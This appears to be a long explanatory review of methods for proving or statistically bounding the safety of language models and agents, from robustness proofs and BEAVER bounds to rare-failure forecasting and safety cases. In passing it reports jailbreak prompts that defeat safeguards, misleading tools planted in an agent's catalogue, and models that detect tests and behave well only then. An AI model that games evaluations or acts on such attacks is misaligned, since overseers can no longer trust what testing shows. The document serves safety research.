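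GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion, or 8,000 times as many. The second-layer tests used inputs of eight tokens, while current models can process hundreds of thousands. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless predicts that researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters, because the bounding methods keep improving.

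### Text has no small neighbourhood

Robustness proofs suit images because a slightly lighter or darker photograph is still a photograph, but text changes in discrete steps. A network represents each sentence or token as a point in a space of many dimensions, and most points in that space correspond to no text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They found that a small region around a sentence is easier to verify but contains few or no other sentences, and that enlarging it to include more makes verification harder.

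In the GPT-2 results, the disturbances were only 3% to 7% as large as the change needed to swap one token for its nearest neighbour, so the certified region contains no text except the original prompt.

Casadio and colleagues instead draw a box around a sentence and several rewordings of it. Their example is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, a question some proposed laws would require it to answer truthfully. The rewordings need to keep the original meaning, but when a language model reworded one such question, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which asks something else. If the box contains both sentences, a proof that the network gives every point in it the same label as the original question also proves that the network mislabels the second sentence.

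Zhang and colleagues tried a similar region, built from five paraphrases and up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual one. In the first layer of a very small model, they certified between 0% and 57% of cases, depending on the sentences and on which part of the layer they checked.

Testing every rewording of a sentence is possible in principle, because text is discrete, but impractical. A 20-word sentence with three synonyms for each word has 4²⁰ versions, about a trillion, even with the word order fixed.

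The output is no easier to specify. A leaked secret or a dangerous answer usually spans many tokens, and each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. Generation is therefore a closed loop, like driving, with a history that grows at every step. A proof about the next token covers only one step of this loop, and proving that the whole answer is safe would require a precise description of every unsafe answer, which nobody has written.

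### Sampling an unknown mix of uses

Sampling avoids most of these problems, because a tester can run a model of any size and have people judge the answers, but choosing what to sample is difficult. Suppose the office agent leaks information in one of every million tasks that involve only internal documents, and in one of every 10,000 replies to outside emails. It leaks about twice per million tasks if 1% of its tasks are such replies, and about 21 times if 20% are. A company can look up this mix in its own records, but no agreed mix exists for a model that serves the whole public, and people find new uses after testing ends.

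Some users also search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, whereas other drivers rarely look for a manoeuvre that will confuse a driverless car. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Once somebody publishes a prompt that works, others can copy it, and the failure rate rises even though the model has not changed. A bound calculated from millions of ordinary requests does not account for this, because the published prompt may never have appeared among them.

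Copies of the same model also share their mistakes. Seven Waymos, for example, entered closed lanes on the same day. A million copies of an agent that each carry out one task a day might together average one failure a day. If the failures are independent, testers can measure that rate. But the same long-run average could come from a rare event, such as a misleading web page that makes 100,000 copies fail on the same day, once in 100,000 days. Testers would then probably see no failures for decades.

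Using a second model to check the first may not help. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data, or adapted from the same original model, are likely to have similar weaknesses.

Khlaaf objects more broadly that it is infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, because hardware wears out at random but software fails systematically, in the same way whenever the same conditions arise. This goes too far if the tasks vary at random. A driving system's faults are also systematic, but its crash rate is still meaningful because traffic varies. Her objection is much stronger when attackers choose the inputs or one event affects many copies of a system.

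Recent models also often write in their reasoning that a task may be a test, so their behaviour in tests may not represent their behaviour in use.

### Does logic rule out verification?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that some limits on verification would remain even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about a million bits long.

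Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x, containing the input, the system's output and the policy that the output should satisfy. P(x) means that the output does satisfy it. The theorem is that, for any fixed, sound proof system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system can prove such statements for arbitrarily large n.
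2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one for a chosen n, and then prints the x in that statement.
3. The program consists of a fixed search procedure and the number n, so its length is a constant plus a small multiple of log n.
4. For large n, this is less than n. A program shorter than n therefore prints x, which contradicts the proved statement that K(x) > n.

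The argument is correct, but it does not depend on the policy, since every step still holds if P(x) is replaced with "x equals x". The theorem is in effect Gregory Chaitin's 1974 result that a proof system cannot establish complexity beyond some limit.

A proof system that can carry out ordinary computations can certify every compliant interaction, however complex, if a program can check the policy. Suppose the policy is that a car's speed command must not exceed 50 km/h, and x contains a million random bits of camera noise followed by the command 40. The complexity of x is enormous, but a proof of compliance only has to compare 40 with 50. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity, but this does not follow, because P(x) may be easy to prove without proving that K(x) > n.

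Older theorems show that no single program can correctly predict the behaviour of every possible program, but they don't rule out proofs about particular systems, such as the collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu. A language model with a limited input length also has a finite number of possible inputs. For GPT-2, which reads at most 1,024 tokens, the number is about 10⁴⁸¹⁴. Checking the next-token calculation for all of them is possible in principle, but it would take far too much computation.

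These objections do not undermine Hasan's practical recommendation to attach a proof to each output, so that a checker only has to confirm that one proof. Certified Control similarly requires a car's complex software to supply evidence that the lane ahead is clear.

### A difference of degree

Driving also takes place in an open world. McDermid and colleagues describe the environment that ISO 21448 addresses as "only partially knowable", and Waymo's engineers did not foresee every closed lane. Waymo still obtained useful bounds on crash rates because it restricted where its cars drove and counted what happened there. A business can restrict a language model in much the same way.

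In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that systems with more freedom to act need more explicit constraints. They are sceptical of relying on generative models alone, because training rewards plausible outputs and a written instruction does not force the model to comply. In their design, the model can propose actions, but separate rules determine which ones the system carries out. Designers limit what the system may do, what it may commit to without approval and how people can override it. Designers relax these limits only when each safety requirement has a measurable warning signal, a planned response and a person responsible for acting on it.

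Suppose a shop lets a language model decide on refunds, but a short ordinary program rejects any refund above £50 and stops after 100 refunds a day. The shop can then lose at most £5,000 a day. If the program is correct, this bound holds for every version of the model, however customers try to cheat. The shop can also check the model's decisions on 3,000 randomly chosen past requests. If all are correct, the error rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, but this bound applies only to the tested version and only while new requests resemble the old ones.

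Neither bound limits what the model writes to customers, which could include dangerous advice about a product. Both bounds also apply only to this shop. The developer may supply the same model to thousands of businesses and to the public, and cannot add up bounds for uses that nobody has described. If a thief copies the model, it can be used without the shop's program. The risk then depends on what the model can do without any safeguards, which has to be assessed in upstream tests.

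## Partial bounds for general-purpose models

An ordinary program around the language model limits the shop's refunds. Researchers can also bound the model's own behaviour if the claim is narrow enough, and one of the narrowest useful claims is about its responses to a single prompt.

### Every response to one prompt

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone with access to the model can read these probabilities directly, without estimating them from samples.

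*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compute bounds that hold with certainty, rather than at some confidence level. Its verifier treats the possible responses as a branching tree. It repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response and runs a checking program on each finished one. Suppose the checker looks for private email addresses. After a few hundred steps, the verifier might have found responses without an address with a total probability of 65%, and responses containing one with a total of 15%. The other 20% belongs to unfinished branches. The probability of a response without an address is then between 65% and 85%, whatever those branches contain.

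The team tested five open-weight models on 300 prompts per task. They called a prompt risky if they could prove the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time, and safe if they could prove the rate is 10% or less.

| Model (parameters) | Insecure code: risky, safe, undecided | Toxic text: risky, safe, undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 103, 54, 143 | 54, 142, 104 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 117, 59, 124 | 281, 1, 18 |
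| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 120, 19, 161 | 262, 0, 38 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 97, 57, 146 | 93, 74, 133 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 155, 25, 120 | 279, 1, 20 |

The counts are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the team picked requests likely to cause trouble and added instructions meant to defeat the models' safeguards. On toxic text, the verifier found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a comparable method that used random samples, and it used less computation. It took about two minutes per prompt.

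These proofs cover models thousands of times larger than the networks in collision-avoidance systems, but only for responses of at most 32 tokens, or about 25 words. The number of branches grows quickly with length. Even at that length, the bounds for the smallest model on toxic text were 22 percentage points apart on average, so the method is far from proving a failure rate of one in a million. Text counted as toxic if a particular classifier gave it a score of at least 0.5.

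The guarantee also depends on how the software picks tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues verified the model's raw probabilities, but many services adjust them to favour likely tokens. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applied the same verifier to prompts designed to extract email addresses from the smaller Qwen3 model. Averaged over ten sets of prompts, the model's chance of revealing an address was between 24% and 48%, at 95% confidence. With one response drawn per prompt at the model's default settings, the interval was 1% to 6%.

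Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, and a reviewer who reads only that reasoning can miss the risk of an insecure answer. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where the reasoning contained a secure draft of some code. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another, they proved that the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe a method that gives only a lower limit on the chance of harm. It steers the search towards harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of those it finds, so the limit is guaranteed. In tests on small models with a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found nothing harmful and gave upper limits between 4% and 28%, while the guided search gave lower limits of up to about one in a million. A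 chance that small matters if somebody can repeat the same prompt a million times, but a lower limit cannot show that a model is safe.

### Conversations and constrained output

A bound for one response weakens quickly over a conversation. If each reply has at least a 99% probability of being safe, whatever came before, the lower bound on the probability that every reply is safe falls to about 82% after 20 replies and 37% after 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping similar turns and bounding the transitions between groups separately, so that the worst kind of turn doesn't determine the bound for all of them.

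If software can check the rule, a simpler option is to make violations impossible. *ChopChop* (2025) describes a way to do this, called constrained decoding. Before the software accepts a token, a monitor checks whether the text so far could still be completed in a way that satisfies the rule. A final check then discards any finished text that breaks the rule. The guarantee depends only on this final check, so it holds even if the monitor makes errors, and it applies to every prompt and to models of any size.

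The shop with the £50 refund limit could use this to ensure that its model only writes well-formed orders within the limit, though an order might still go to the wrong customer.

### Proofs about very small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on accuracy over every possible input for transformers with about 8,000 parameters. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to identify the largest.

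There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. The average accuracy over 151 separately trained models was 99.92%. The team wanted a proof that took less computation and didn't require trying every input, so they tried to reverse engineer how the models do the task, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, so when 62 and 63 are the only candidates, 63 gets about 77% of the attention. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore examine the parts of the network separately, and consider only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

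| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Arithmetic operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use the separate parts of the network | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of what each part does | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses under five percentage points. The third loses far more because the explanation is only approximately right. Attention doesn't depend only on the size of the number, and the weights contain small leftovers that look like noise. A proof has to assume that all the leftovers combine in the most damaging way, though in practice they mostly don't. Gross and colleagues regard the build-up of these worst-case errors as a key obstacle, and it would presumably get worse with more layers.

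Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) followed up on *Compact Proofs*. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a test of explanations, since a faithful explanation of a network yields a tighter bound from a shorter proof. That may be the method's best use for now. GPT-2 small has about 15,000 times as many parameters as these models, and nobody has specified "predict the next word correctly" as precisely as "name the largest number".

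### Certificates for a population of prompts

Statistical bounds work for a model of any size, provided that testers can define a population of prompts to sample from.

Even ordinary benchmark scores need error bars. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 93.6% to 96.4%. If the questions come in groups of ten about the same text, and the model tends to get a whole group right or wrong, the answers aren't independent and the interval could be three times as wide.

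Measuring a failure rate precisely takes many runs when failures are rare. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million runs. They needed up to 156 times fewer runs with importance sampling, which tests failure-prone cases more often and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. The method worked well because the failures were far from random. On one arithmetic problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On another problem, two models that both scored above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

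Kim and colleagues could do this because each problem was a template with about 100,000 variations, and they knew the probability of each. They also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. A company that wants the same precision for its office agent would first have to describe the agent's tasks in a similar way.

*Lumos* is a programming language for writing such descriptions. The user specifies how to generate prompts at random, for example by walking through a network of related questions to build a conversation. The software runs the samples and computes the bound. Another team can then inspect the population of prompts, change it and repeat the test.

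The populations can include other people's attempts to mislead a model. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) studied agents that choose from a catalogue of 300 software tools, some of which strangers may have published. In each trial, a second model added five misleading tools in each of ten rounds, adapting them to the agent's previous choice. These tools had labels such as "official" or copied the names of real ones. After 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the agents' chance of choosing correctly was about 20% in the two hardest tests, for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

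That figure sounds worse than it is, because the agent had to choose correctly in all ten rounds. An agent that chose correctly 85% of the time, independently in each round, would also succeed in only about 20% of trials. Still, a single wrong choice could cause harm if the tool can delete files or read private data.

Most of these published certificates show that a model is unreliable, which is easier than showing that it is safe because testers only need to find enough failures in the population they chose. For instance, Wadhwa and colleagues found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of their prompts about private addresses were risky for every model they tested. To certify a useful level of safety, testers would have to account for nearly everything the model might do, in a population that matches its real use.

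### Ten thousand clean trials and a billion requests

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 requests, drawn at random from real use, and finds no failures. The model will then answer a billion requests. By the zero-failure rule, its failure rate is below 0.03% at 95% confidence, which still allows 300,000 failures. Much lower rates would also have produced a clean test:

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean test | Expected failures in a billion requests |
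|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 1 |

The clean test doesn't distinguish between the last three rows. The developer needs 3 million clean trials to show that a billion requests will lead to at most 1,000 failures on average.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. A prompt that produced a harmless response might produce a harmful one if someone repeated it a million times. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p of a harmful response and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is. They extend the line to forecast the scores of prompts too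 rare to appear in the test.

In terms of p, the straight line means that −log₁₀ p shrinks by the same factor each time the prompts become ten times rarer. If one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶, then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 2.5 for one in a million, a failure probability of about 0.3%. For one prompt in a billion, the failure probability is about 9%. A developer who ran each of 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

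Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for dangerous instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method needs good estimates of tiny probabilities, which can take many samples per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results.

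The forecasts come with no guarantee, so they aren't assurance bounds. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from 10,000 trials to a billion requests requires a factor of 100,000. They also assumed that the prompts in deployment will be of the same kinds as those in the test.

A rare kind of prompt can make the forecast wrong even when that assumption holds. Suppose one request in 100,000 uses a trick that always works. The 10,000 trials have a 90% chance of containing no such request, and the scores of the other requests don't reveal the trick. Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) show that missing a category like this biases the forecast downwards. They also used the method to forecast how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word, given real prompts that users or software had marked as toxic. The forecast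 was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast works. Training repeatedly splits the prompts into a small test set and a large set that represents real use, and penalises the model for the forecast's error. A safeguard stops the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this method cut the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. In a reinforcement learning task with rare traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training for a higher reward did. The idea is appealing, but it can only help with kinds of prompts that resemble something in training.

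### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing can never provide enough assurance for very capable systems. Attackers look for inputs that the testers missed, and the world changes after the test, partly because of AI. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

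They propose that developers build systems with three additional components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

In Bak and Tran's proof about the rounded ACAS Xu system, the equations of motion are the world model, the 500-foot limit is the specification, and the backward search is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to systems that act in far more complicated environments. The guarantee can be absolute, but it can also be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

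One objection is that nobody can write the specification, because a rule such as "never take an action that harms a human" requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that both are hard to formalise in general, but they answer that theoretical definitions exist and that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. They add that a verifier could check several specifications at once, or a range weighted by plausibility. They also want society to decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

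The world model seems even harder to build. It should include every future effect that bears on the specification, including how people react when a system writes to millions of them. The proposed answer is to use many candidate models and allow for more outcomes than could really happen. This works for braking, which has physical limits, but people's reactions to a message have no such limits. A model that included every possible reaction would probably make it impossible to prove anything useful.

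The proposal also depends on testing, because someone has to check the world model against past data. A shift in conditions that undermines an ordinary test can therefore undermine the world model too. But the approach does give outsiders an explicit list of assumptions to challenge one at a time, which is more than most evaluations of language models provide.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists research priorities from a conference with over 100 participants from 11 countries. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, three of Dalrymple's co-authors, were on its planning committee. The paper concluded that the current science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks" and described quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open area of research. This implies that strong assurance for the most capable models was still a research goal.

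Progress since then has mostly been on the components. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model of their surroundings together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error the simplification introduces. That would address one of the gaps, but the complete system is still a proposal.

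### Proving the product

Verifying a model's output may be easier than verifying the model itself. If a language model writes a program and a proof shows that the program is correct, it doesn't matter how the model produced it. Hasan's suggestion of attaching a proof to each output works the same way.

The main obstacle to formal verification used to be that proofs like the one for the seL4 kernel took a lot of labour, and few engineers could write them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that coding agents will greatly reduce this labour, so that engineers could verify many components that were previously impractical to verify. A small, trusted program checks every step of a proof, so it would reject a wrong proof from an agent.

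Formal verification is promising for the infrastructure around a model. Suppose a company runs an agent inside a sandbox, a closed environment, and proves that no program inside can open a network connection. The proof holds whatever the agent writes, even if a more capable model replaces it. It doesn't cover an employee who copies the agent's text into an email.

Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to decide what to prove. Suppose an engineer specifies that a sorting program must output a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because it doesn't also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The complete specification for sorting is well known, but engineers may discover a missing requirement for a payroll system or a medical records database only after the omission has hurt somebody.

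Verifying agents' plans raises the same problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on the subject, finds that software often translates plain-language rules into formal logic that is well formed but has the wrong meaning, and warns that this can create false assurance. For example, the rule "don't email customers without approval" might be translated to require only that some approval comes before each email. A single approval on Monday would then permit a thousand emails on Friday, and a verifier would correctly prove that a plan to send them complies with the translated rule.

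Checking each action as the agent works is the most mature approach, and the only one the survey found in real products, but its guarantees cover only the next step or few steps. Blocking an action can also cause harm, since stopping a refund halfway may leave a customer with neither the goods nor the money. In one study of agents that handle transactions, a checker intercepted most unsafe actions, but the agents still often failed to complete their tasks safely.

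### General models that drive

A car that uses a large vision-language model combines a general model with a defined operating domain, so testers at least know what to sample. Chaudhary and colleagues used a driving simulator to question two such models with 7 billion parameters each. For each question and type of weather they generated 200 scenes and calculated a 95% interval for the share of correct answers:

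| Question | Llava, clear | Llava, heavy rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop here? | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | 58–73% | 48–63% | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Chaudhary and colleagues single out Qwen2-VL's right turns in heavy rain as a critical safety risk. The correct answer in that test was always "yes", but in their example the model answered that the car should not turn because of poor visibility. Wrongly refusing to turn is mostly an inconvenience, and Llava's answers about stopping are more alarming. In clear weather it was right less than half the time, and one of its answers was to continue towards a clearly visible barrier.

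Both models are old and small, and newer ones would surely do better. But the test has too few scenes even for a better model. A perfect score on 200 scenes shows only that the error rate is below 1.5%, which at one decision a second allows an error about every 67 seconds. SanDRA checks a language model's driving decisions against the possible movements of other vehicles, so it does not need the model to have a very low error rate.

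### Safety cases for general models

In 2025 safety engineers at the University of York, including McDermid, proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, a structure for safety cases that covers both narrow systems and general-purpose models. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy. An integrated case connects the technical evidence about a model to the people and organisations that use it. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which starts from a particular context of use. The structure doesn't supply any numbers, but a safety case that follows it can include partial bounds.

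The office agent from the earlier example must not leak confidential information in more than one task per million. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 million tasks without a leak. But if 99% of its tasks involve only internal documents, and a verified program blocks every message to an outsider during those tasks, leaks can happen only in the remaining 1%, when the agent replies to outside emails. If the company then tests 30,000 such replies and finds no leak, it can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below one in 10,000 for replies and below one in a million for all tasks.

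The proof cuts the testing by a factor of 100. The result still assumes that the test emails resemble the ones that outsiders, including attackers, will send, and that replies to outsiders remain 1% of the agent's work.
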